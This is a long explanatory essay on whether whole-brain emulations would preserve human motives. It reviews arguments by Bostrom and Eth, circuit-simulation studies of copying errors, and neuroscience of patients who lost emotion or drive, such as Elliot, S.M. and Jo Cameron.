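Someone who copies a brain may lose a drive without noticing, or damage it, whereas an engineer who follows Byrnes's scheme leaves out drives such as hunger or guilt on purpose and knows what is missing. Brain injuries can remove or damage drives in people, but nobody has yet copied a brain well enough to study the result. The evidence so far consists of arguments about what such a copy would be like, simulations of very small circuits, and crude models of whole insect brains.

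### Why a partial copy may be riskier than a full one

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that neuromorphic AI, a partial copy of the brain, is the least safe kind. Eth draws this argument as a J-shaped curve. Expected safety falls as an AI becomes more like a brain, because the design gets messier, then rises steeply as the AI approaches a complete copy, which would have human compassion. The curve only illustrates the argument, and nobody has measured any point on it.

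Bostrom also worries about how people would build a partial copy. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation), he compares borrowing from the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers, which takes less understanding than working them out. Even if people aim for full emulation, he expects their first copies to be crude and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

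The effect of an imperfect copy depends on which parts of the brain are distorted. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that a copy might need to be more accurate to inherit human values than to do useful work. For example, an emulated accountant might still know tax law perfectly but no longer mind if her clients go to prison. A company that tested her only on tax returns would think the copy had worked, because a change in her motives might not show up in her work as quickly as an error in her skills. If Byrnes is right about the Steering Subsystem, a scan that captured the cortex well but the hypothalamus badly could produce such a copy, because most of what she had learned would be in the cortex.

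Her new indifference could still last for the rest of her career. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think damaged motives would keep changing or would stop producing action.

Eth is not very worried about small mistakes in an emulation. He says the brain is resilient to small disturbances, and that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. He adds that a dangerous emulation would start with roughly human abilities, and none of the billions of people with those abilities has taken over the world. His point about screening seems optimistic, because psychological tests were designed to find faults that people have, and a copying error could produce one that no person has ever had.

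Later upgrades could also change the values of a perfect copy. Eth expects emulations to avoid becoming someone they didn't want to be. But he also describes the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that a competitive market would favour whichever tweaks made emulations more profitable, and their owners might care less about preserving the original person.

Even a faithful copy isn't obviously a good thing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the safety case for emulation weak, since emulations aren't clearly more trustworthy than other AI. One member of the *Superintelligence* reading group suggested copying elephant brains instead, because elephants don't hunt or make war, but another replied that they kill hundreds of people a year.

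People also disagree about whether work on full emulation would lead to partial copies. Bostrom thinks it probably would. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg thought it needn't, because you can copy a brain's details without understanding its algorithms. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively conclude that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Most of the dangers they discuss, such as thieves stealing the computing time that emulations need to run, would arise even with flawless copies.

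### What small circuits show about copying errors

Eth's claim that the brain tolerates small errors is easier to test on a circuit of only a few cells. In lobsters, a cluster of neurons controls the stomach muscles. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model cells, one for each group, joined by seven synapses. They made five or six versions of each cell, which gave 150 combinations of cells. They also gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell at a nearly fixed voltage, which gave 135,000 combinations of strengths. They then ran all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

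About 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst. 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) fell within the normal range on all 15 measures, and they included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested, but the seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in real lobsters. In one pair of circuits with very similar rhythms, every property the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

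So a copy of this circuit could be wrong in many details and still work. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed, so the values have to suit one another, and you couldn't pick them at random.

Suppose a toy circuit has two settings, x and y, and works when x times y is close to 1. The settings (0.1, 10) work, and so do (10, 0.1). If a copying error doubles x in the first circuit, the product becomes 2 and the circuit fails, but it works again if y falls to 5. If you instead build a third circuit by averaging the settings of the two working ones, you get (5.05, 5.05), whose product is about 25.5, so the new circuit fails by a wide margin.

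Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found the same effect in a simulated neuron. They made 2,000 versions of it by setting five conductances at random, each a measure of how easily a particular electric current can flow through the cell's membrane. In 164 versions, the neuron fired one spike per burst, but a neuron built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three.

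| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second example | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third example | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

The potassium figures are for one of the neuron's potassium currents, and all the figures are in millisiemens per square centimetre. A second spike needs enough sodium current to start it and enough potassium current to reset the cell after the first, so a neuron short of either fires only once. The average neuron had enough of both. Of 500 further neurons with conductances near the average, only 28% fired single spikes.

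This matters for brain copying because neuroscientists can rarely measure everything in one animal, so they often combine measurements from several. Eth mentions simulating a generic human brain instead of a particular person's, and that project would face the problem throughout. But Golowasch and colleagues say that averaging often works well, and in their model it worked for the neurons that fired two or more spikes.

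A scan of one brain would avoid averaging but might still miss important differences between cells. Microscope images show which neurons connect and give some idea of how strongly, but they reveal much less about each cell's electrical properties. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses that behave quite differently because their cells differ. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study, tested 100 working versions of the same circuit and found that they tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their cells. If larger brains are similar, a scan would best record the synapses, where errors do less harm.

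*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* also points out that two circuits can look identical until something disturbs them. A copied brain might therefore behave like the original on an ordinary day but quite differently under stress. To find out whether its goals would last, researchers would have to test it in a wide range of conditions.

Living neurons can correct some of their errors. When a genetic change alters one type of channel in a cell's membrane, other channels may change to compensate. A copy that included this process might repair some of the damage done in copying. Prinz and colleagues leave open whether each cell can compensate by itself or whether the circuit also needs feedback from the muscles, which a brain without a body wouldn't get.

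Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits vary. Their doubt is reasonable, because a circuit that works in a computer may never occur in a lobster. But real cells do vary a good deal. Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crab preparations, and each varied by a factor of about three or four.

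Circuits behind motives are harder to test than those that control the stomach. Prinz and colleagues could tell whether a stomach circuit worked by comparing it with recordings from 99 lobsters. No comparable recordings exist for curiosity or loyalty, so we don't know how much the circuits behind them could change before a person wanted something different.

### What brain emulation has achieved

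The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Using the map to build a working simulation of the worm has proved much harder, partly because the map doesn't show how strong the connections are or whether each one excites or inhibits. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, treats recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections and building a simulation as separate problems, and for the worm, mapping is far ahead of simulation.

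The best-known model of a whole adult brain is of a fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron follows the same simple rule, with the same settings: it adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model to the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger this movement, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of these predictions.

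Giving every neuron the same properties is a drastic simplification, but the feeding circuit still worked. This is good evidence that a crude copy can preserve some of what a brain does.

But hunger doesn't affect the model's feeding reflex. A hungry fly will extend its proboscis for a weaker sugar solution than a fly that has just eaten, partly because dopamine makes its taste neurons more sensitive. The model leaves out hormones and the slower effects of dopamine and other neuromodulators. It also has no gut and doesn't learn, so it would respond to the hundredth drop of sugar exactly as it did to the first.

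Its neurons are also silent until an experimenter stimulates them. The researchers chose this resting state to keep the model simple, so it doesn't support the view that a mind without evolved drives would be inert. Real neurons often fire without any outside stimulus, and a more detailed model could include this spontaneous firing without including a drive such as hunger.

Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a detailed simulated fly body that walks and flies realistically. They trained an artificial network to control it by rewarding the network for moving the body as real flies move, so its goal came from them and not from a fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated body connected to a version of Shiu's brain model. That model doesn't include the nerve cord, which contains much of the circuitry that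 moves a fly's legs, so other software has to turn the model's signals into steps.

Work on mice is at an earlier stage. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. If Byrnes is right that most drives come from outside the cortex, we can't learn from a simulated cortex alone whether a copied mouse would still want cheese, or whether that desire would last.

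None of these systems has a motive of its own that could last or fade, or a copied reward signal that it could tamper with. The circuit studies give some reason to expect that a brain copy would tolerate copying errors and some reason to expect that it would be fragile. Nobody can check which tendency matters more for motivation until a copy includes an animal's drives as well as its wiring.

### What we would owe a faulty copy

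Checking a copy would mean running it, even though it might go wrong. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". He thinks it may be wrong to switch such an emulation off if it would be wrong to let a person with the same injuries die. It isn't clear whether researchers could store it instead and try to make a better one.

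In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he says this might lead to a large number of emulated "patients" who use up resources, teach researchers nothing new and have no realistic chance of a cure. The chance of a cure may be better than that, since software is easier to edit than a brain. But researchers would have to find the fault before they could repair it, and the circuit studies suggest that this could be hard. They would also have to decide whether the repaired emulation was still the same patient.

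*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes using functional tests to decide how much detail an emulation needs. Such tests could catch some faults early, particularly in animals. They would have to cover what the copy wants as well as what it can do, because tests of ability alone would miss a fault like the accountant's.

A faulty copy might also be able to suffer. Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer, so he recommends assuming that an emulated animal feels whatever the real animal would. For an emulated mouse, he suggests virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain system. Either could spare the mouse pain, if it can feel any, but would make the experiment a worse test of whether a copied animal's motives survive, because avoiding pain is one of those motives.

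## People who have lost emotion or drive

Neurologists have studied many people whose brain injuries took away some of their emotion or drive but left their reasoning largely intact, though nobody has made an emulation with such damage. The best known of these patients is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994) and who appears in medical papers as EVR.

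### Elliot

Elliot was in his thirties, with a good job and a family, when surgeons removed a tumour from just above his eyes. They also had to remove damaged tissue from both frontal lobes, mainly in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were normal. But at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, by size or by their relevance to the case. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing the menus and seating and driving to each place to see how busy it was, and still not decide. He lost his job, then his savings in a venture with a disreputable partner. His marriage ended, and a second one ended soon after.

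Damasio noticed that Elliot described all this without distress. Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. When psychologists gave him awkward social situations to think about, he could list the possible responses and their likely consequences as well as anyone, but after one such session he added that he "still wouldn't know what to do".

Hume would have recognised the problem, since Elliot knew what would cause what and still had no preference. But Elliot could still act, and his trouble was mostly with choosing well. He sometimes needed prompting to get up for work, but he also went into business and remarried.

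Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. "Somatic" means "of the body", and the survey *Unconscious knowledge* describes the hypothesis as a scientific version of "gut feeling".

1. Something goes badly and your body reacts. You lend money to a charming stranger, he disappears, and your stomach turns.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that reaction.
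3. When another charming stranger asks for a loan, the link brings back some of the reaction. Sometimes the body really changes, and sometimes the brain skips the body and behaves as if it had changed.
4. The reaction marks the loan as a bad option before you have finished thinking about it, so you have fewer options left to consider.

A person without these markers would have to reason through every option, as Elliot did with restaurants. This is the same motivational problem that Gros describes, and in this account bodily reactions solve it.

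Even if Damasio is right, the last step needs only a quick, learned signal that one option is better than another. A chess program that has learned to judge positions has such a signal without having a body. Damasio also accepts that a marker can influence someone who doesn't notice it. So the hypothesis could explain Elliot's difficulty without implying that every possible mind needs feelings to choose.

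### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game in 1994 to reproduce this kind of failure in the laboratory. The review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the rules. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins some money, but some also carry a loss. The player isn't told which decks are good.

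| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | Gain $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gain $250 |

Healthy players gradually moved from A and B to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B, and Elliot did no better when the researchers retested him over the following months.

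*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review, describes the three explanations that Bechara and colleagues considered. The patients might be unusually attracted by rewards, unusually indifferent to punishments, or insensitive to future consequences of either kind. To decide between these, the researchers made a version of the task in which the punishments came immediately and the rewards came later. Someone unusually attracted by rewards should have done better on this version, but the patients still chose the worse decks. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences.

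In 1997, Bechara and colleagues also measured players' *skin conductance*, which rises when a person sweats slightly, and stopped the game at intervals to ask them what they thought was going on. After about ten cards, healthy players began to sweat more before they reached for a bad deck, though they couldn't yet say that anything was wrong with it. Most could explain the difference between the decks by about the eightieth card, and the rest chose well without ever being able to explain it. The six patients with ventromedial damage reacted when they won or lost, but never began to sweat more before choosing from a bad deck. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but continued to choose them.

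These three patients are the experiment's best evidence for Damasio's view. They knew the facts and wanted to win, but the knowledge didn't change what they did.

### What else could explain the results

In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the claim by Bechara and colleagues that the bodily reaction guided healthy players before they knew which decks were better. They had healthy people play the same game but asked them much more detailed questions, such as how much they expected to win or lose on average from each deck. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and some knew it before they acted on it. The questions in the original experiment were probably too vague to detect this knowledge.

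That undermines the claim that the body reacts to the bad decks before the person consciously knows which they are. But Maia and McClelland tested no patients, so their result doesn't explain why someone would identify the bad decks and still draw from them. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, points out that the hypothesis also gives conscious reasoning a role, and that it claims only that emotion comes first and contributes to that reasoning.

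The order of the cards offers a simpler explanation. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* describes a version in which the first eight cards of deck B have no losses. A player who tries them wins $800, while eight cards from deck D bring only $400. The ninth card from B then costs $1,250. To do well, the player must first learn that B is good and then unlearn it, which psychologists call *reversal learning*. Patients with ventromedial damage often find this hard even in tasks without gambling.

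Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people (Fellows, 2007, *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*). If these patients were insensitive to the future, they should have failed this version too, because the bad decks still lost money over time.

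Bechara's version of the task with early punishments doesn't count against Fellows and Farah. The better decks looked bad at first, so players had to overcome a bad first impression instead of a good one, and a patient who couldn't revise first impressions would lose at both this version and the original.

This explanation partly fits Elliot's life. Someone who can't revise a first impression may well stay with a crooked business partner. But it explains his trouble choosing restaurants less well, since he had no first impression strong enough to decide for him.

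Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the hypothesis in 2006 and found weaker support for it than its fame suggested. One problem is that players may sweat before choosing from the bad decks, A and B, because those decks involve larger sums. When an experiment gave the *good* decks the larger sums, players sweated more before choosing those. Another problem is that people whose spinal injuries cut off much of the feedback from their bodies can still play the game well. Damasio can answer that their brains use the "as if" route, but that answer makes the hypothesis very hard to test.

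Healthy players also choose less sensibly than the usual account implies. In *Brain maps of Iowa gambling task*, Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2008) found that people's choices depended strongly on how often a deck produced losses. This favours deck B, which produces only one loss in ten cards but loses money overall, over deck C, which produces five losses in ten cards but makes money overall.

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019), the most recent meta-analysis of the sweating evidence, reviewed 20 studies, five of which had not measured reactions before the choice. Across 15 studies, people who reacted more beforehand did somewhat better at the game, with a correlation of 0.22. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in sweating go with about 5% of the variation in players' results. Even this small link may not mean that the reaction helps, because a player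 who has already worked out that a deck is bad has a reason to be nervous about it.

So bodily reactions may contribute to good decisions, but the gambling task doesn't show that people need them. Much of the patients' failure at the task comes from difficulty in revising what they have learned.

### Testing whether choices are consistent

The gambling task requires memory, learning and a tolerance for risk, and a problem with any of these could affect performance. To look at preference alone, Fellows and Farah (2007) asked people which of two foods, colours or famous people they liked better. Patients with ventromedial damage made circular choices, like the diner's among soup, salad and cheese, more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did.

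In *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012) repeated the experiment with 15 ventromedial patients, 8 patients with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. This time the categories were fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. Each category had 12 items, or 66 pairs, so each person made 330 choices. The ventromedial patients were again the most erratic. Those with damage on both sides of the brain made an average of 40 inconsistent choices, and those with damage on one side made about 24, though with only five patients in each subgroup the difference could easily be chance.

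The ventromedial patients judged which line was longer or which man looked older about as well as the others did, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention. They also chose as quickly as healthy people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that damage like Elliot's generally makes people dither endlessly.

Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) used a test from economics in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*. Participants chose between bundles of fruit juice and chocolate bars on 11 sheets of paper. The bundles on each sheet all cost the same in total, at prices the participants weren't shown. If a chocolate bar cost as much as three juices, for example, the options could be six juices and two bars, three juices and three bars, or four bars and no juice. The prices and the budget changed from sheet to sheet.

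A participant fails the test if no single ranking of the bundles could produce all her choices. Suppose she takes two chocolate bars when she could have had six juices, and on another sheet she takes two juices when she could have had six chocolate bars. Her first choice implies that she ranks two bars above six juices. If more is always better, she must also rank six bars above two juices, but her second choice implies the opposite.

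According to *Researchers determine region of the brain necessary for making decisions about economic value* (2011), on Medical Xpress, all but one of the patients with ventromedial damage made at least one inconsistent choice, while most of the healthy group made none. Participants could look back and correct earlier answers, and knew they would receive one of the bundles they chose.

These experiments seem to show that damage to a region involved in emotion destroys consistent choice, but circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) can also come from a ranking that changes during the test. If the experimenter asks about each pair only once, a person whose ranking is consistent at any moment but shifts slightly within minutes can look the same as a person whose preferences are circular.

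Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, separated the two by repeating the same questions. (Kable also worked on the juice and chocolate study.) People chose between five artworks, five brands of chocolate and five gambles, and saw each pair 15 times, usually over two days.

The test works with percentages. Take any three items, and write P(soup, salad) for how often someone chooses soup over salad. If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, then

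P(soup, salad) + P(salad, cheese) − P(soup, cheese) ≤ 1

A diner who wavers might choose soup over salad 70% of the time, salad over cheese 70%, and soup over cheese 60%. Her sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8, so she passes. A diner with circular preferences might choose soup over salad 90% of the time, salad over cheese 90%, and soup over cheese only 10%. Her sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so she fails, and a waiter could use her as a money pump.

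Yu and colleagues also counted inconsistent choices in the old way, using other items that people saw in each pairing only once.

| Group | People | Inconsistent choices, counted the old way | Tests that found circular preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 13 | 9.93% | 0 of 39 |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.09% | 1 of 30 |
| Healthy | 20 | 5.71% | 5 of 60 |

The old count gave rates roughly similar to those in Fellows and Farah's experiment, so these patients were probably not unusual. But none of them had circular preferences. They changed their minds more often. Yu and colleagues fitted a model of decision-making to everyone's choices and reaction times, and the only part that differed between the groups was random variation.

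However, somebody who tossed a coin for every choice would easily pass this test, with a score of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The patients varied in how close they came to choosing at random. One chose her favourite of the five artworks over her least favourite all 15 times, while another did so only 9 times out of 15. The researchers had also picked artworks and chocolates that most people like about equally, and small changes of mind matter most when the options are nearly tied. These results don't show whether the same patients would waver between keeping and leaving a job.

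So after the damage, choices remained reasonably consistent but were slightly less steady over time. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, similarly describes the inconsistencies as small. It notes that some studies don't find them and that the patients still make decisions readily.

Another experiment suggests that such patients can have a feeling without acting on it. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* describes people who learned that different actions earned different foods. They then ate one of the foods until they were tired of it, at which point most people stop working for it. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing it, even though their ratings of its pleasantness changed just as healthy people's did. These patients are therefore a poor model of a philosophical Vulcan, who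 would have no such feelings.

Schneider and Koenigs (2017) also list many other abilities that suffer after this kind of damage, including empathy, moral judgement, memory and imagining the future. Blunted emotion is therefore only one possible reason why a patient chooses badly.

### When less emotion helps

Damasio describes another patient with ventromedial damage, who drove to the laboratory on an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded, but the patient remembered that braking on ice is a mistake, steered gently and drove on. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each one. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine.

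In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues looked for a game that would favour someone like him. Each player began with $20 and had 20 chances to invest $1 on a coin toss. The player lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. On average, investing turned $1 into $1.25, so the best policy was to invest every time. A player who did this had about a 13% chance of winning fewer than eight tosses and so finishing with less than $20.

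The main group consisted of 15 patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps the ventromedial region), the amygdala, or the insular and somatosensory cortex, all of which play a part in emotion. Shiv and colleagues compared them with 19 healthy people and with 7 patients whose damage was elsewhere.

| | Damage to emotion circuits | Healthy | Other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
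| Rounds invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups at first invested in most rounds. Healthy people then became cautious, especially after losing, although losing one toss does not change the odds of the next. The patients with damage to emotion circuits kept investing in most rounds.

Luck exaggerated the difference in the final sums. With average luck, the three groups would have finished with about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00. The share of rounds in which each group invested is the better measure, and the patients' share was still much higher.

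A player who just likes risk would also do well in this game, even without understanding the odds. The same patients had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, where taking risks costs money. Shiv and colleagues suggest the important difference may be that players knew the odds of the coin toss but had to discover what the decks contained.

Knowing the odds isn't enough to bet well, though. In *Differential effects of insular and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions on risky decision-making*, Clark, Bechara and colleagues (2008) told players the odds and let them decide how much to bet. Sensible players bet more when they are more likely to win. Patients with insular damage didn't adjust their bets to the odds, and they went bankrupt more often. Patients with ventromedial damage bet heavily at all odds. Shiv's four patients with insular or somatosensory damage had invested in 91.3% of rounds,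 the highest rate of any group in that study. Investing so steadily helped them because investing was always the right choice in that game, but it would have hurt them in a game where the right choice changed.

Some results are harder to explain as a taste for risk. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied 17 people with damage to one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one person with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, then chose how much to bet. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one more than the patients did, although doing so made no sense in this game.

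People with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that shrinks the frontal lobes and blunts emotion, also avoid an inconsistency called the *Allais paradox*. In the usual example, you first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, most people choose the chance of $5 million.

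No utility function allows both choices. Write u(1) and u(5) for the utility of $1 million and $5 million, and count nothing as 0. Taking the certain million means that

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5)

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5). But choosing the chance of $5 million in the second case implies the opposite, 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1).

One explanation is that people imagine how they would feel if they turned down a guaranteed million and got nothing. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* suggests that the patients don't anticipate this regret, though damage to their response to rewards might also explain the result. The same patients took more risks in another task, so the disease removed one inconsistency without making them good decision-makers.

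These experiments count against the claim that a mind always reasons worse with less emotion. But in a 2005 article from Stanford's business school, where he worked, Shiv stressed that people with this kind of brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

### Patients who start almost nothing

Elliot acted unwisely, but he did act. A rarer condition comes much closer to the inert mind that Gros describes. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues reported on patients who could think and move normally but did almost nothing unless somebody told them to. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin, but started at once when his son told him to move.

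Neurologists call this condition loss of psychic self-activation, auto-activation deficit or athymhormia. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, a case report, describes patients with almost no initiative who say that their minds are empty. Outside stimulation temporarily reverses the condition, which rarely goes away. The damage is usually to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, a group of deep structures that help to start and select actions. According to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy in Frontotemporal Dementia*, such patients may stay silent in the same place all day.

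Some of these people have no measurable problem with reasoning. Laplane's patients could answer questions and do well on intelligence tests, because the examiner gave them a reason to think. When left alone, they didn't get bored. A few counted in their heads for long periods or repeated some small action. In this they were rather like Chalmers's pure thinker, which has only a brute disposition to go on thinking.

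These patients behave much like the waiting robot that Gros found implausible. They are good evidence that the ability to reason is not enough to make people act, so they partly support the worry that a purely rational mind would not stay active.

But these patients will act if someone asks them to. His son's request was enough for the man with the lawnmower, even though it didn't restore his hunger or his pride. The effect of a request soon fades in these patients, but nothing about reasoning explains why it should fade in a machine. If an AI got its goal from a designer, that instruction could be permanent.

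It also isn't clear that these patients have lost their feelings. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* says that their emotions are usually flat and short-lived and that they take little pleasure in anything. But *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes a theory by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois in which the patients still process the emotional side of a situation but no longer connect a reward with the behaviour that would obtain it.

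In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested something close to this theory by asking 13 patients with the condition to squeeze a handgrip. The patients could vary their force when told how hard to squeeze. But when squeezing harder would win more money, they squeezed about equally hard for large and small sums. Their skin conductance still rose more for the larger sums, as it does in other people, so they seemed to register that more money was at stake.

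If that is right, the patients are more like Strawson's Weather Watchers, who care about the weather but never do anything, than like philosophical Vulcans. Their motivation would have failed while much of the system that produces affect still worked. Skin conductance doesn't show whether they *felt* more excited, so the experiment doesn't settle how much affect remained. Still, it gives another reason to think that motivation and feeling can occur separately, and animals that lose dopamine provide much more direct evidence.

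### Growing up without fear or pain

All of this evidence comes from brains that evolved to use emotion. A car won't run without its engine because the rest of the car was designed to depend on it, while a bicycle works without one. In the same way, Elliot's injury may have left him with a decision-making system that depended on a signal it no longer received. A mind designed without emotion wouldn't need that signal.

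Most of the patients also lost the function as adults, after decades of learning with it. Elliot knew how people ought to behave because he had grown up with normal emotions. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two people who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. As young adults, both had normal intelligence, but they lied and stole, made no plans for the future and, unlike Elliot, reasoned poorly about moral problems. Their cases are stronger evidence than Elliot's that human beings need emotion, since they suggest that his early learning had protected him. But their brain damage may also have deprived them of other abilities that children need in order to learn from experience.

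A woman known as S.M. has a much narrower loss of emotion. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed the *amygdala* on both sides of her brain when she was young. The amygdala is a small structure that helps the brain detect and respond to threats. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a 2026 review, says that she has a profound absence of fear but largely normal happiness and anger. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that she couldn't recognise fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, but she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones.

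Justin Feinstein and colleagues tried to frighten her by showing her horror films and taking her through a haunted house. They also took her to a pet shop, where she held a snake and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones, although she had always told the researchers that she hated snakes. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked past the park the next day.

S.M. has raised children and kept many ordinary aims for years, but she lacks a quick way of turning knowledge about danger into caution. She could say that she disliked snakes, but the dislike had little effect when one was in front of her. If a mind relied on reasoning to avoid danger, as the chess robot would, its conclusions would need to control what it did.

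S.M. can still feel fear. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues asked her to breathe air high in carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and she panicked. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* had already questioned whether the amygdala is necessary for feeling fear, partly because young monkeys with damage to it can show more fear in social situations. The amygdala may be needed to recognise certain external threats, while other parts of the brain can produce the fear itself.

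Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, had no brain injury. Doctors became curious about her in her sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after a normally very painful operation. She often noticed that she had burned herself only when she smelled her burning skin. She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene*, traced this to her genes. Her body makes less than usual of an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that affects pain, mood and memory, so she has unusually high levels of it. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* later examined how the missing piece of DNA does this.

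Cameron is better evidence than Elliot about a mind *built* with weaker evolved drives, because she was born this way and her brain developed with the condition. She worked, married and brought up a family, so strong pain and anxiety can't be necessary for staying active or keeping goals. But she is cheerful and affectionate, so her case doesn't show how someone with no affect would manage. She also reports being forgetful, which may be another effect of the anandamide.

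People who feel no pain often do much worse. Children with this condition may chew their tongues or walk on broken bones, even after their parents have explained the danger. The surgeon Paul Brand saw similar injuries in people with leprosy who had lost the feeling in their hands, and he tried to give them an artificial replacement. His team put pressure sensors in gloves and connected them to a warning signal. Patients ignored lights and buzzers when they were busy, so the team tried electric shocks, which were much harder to ignore. But patients could still turn the system off, and when one wanted to finish a job that set off the shocks, he would switch it off, do the job, and switch it on again.

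## Animal experiments that separate wanting from liking

Schmidt's patients did not squeeze harder when offered more money, although they did sweat more. Rats and mice allow better tests of this split between motivation and pleasure, because researchers can remove one chemical from an animal's brain and then measure how much is left.

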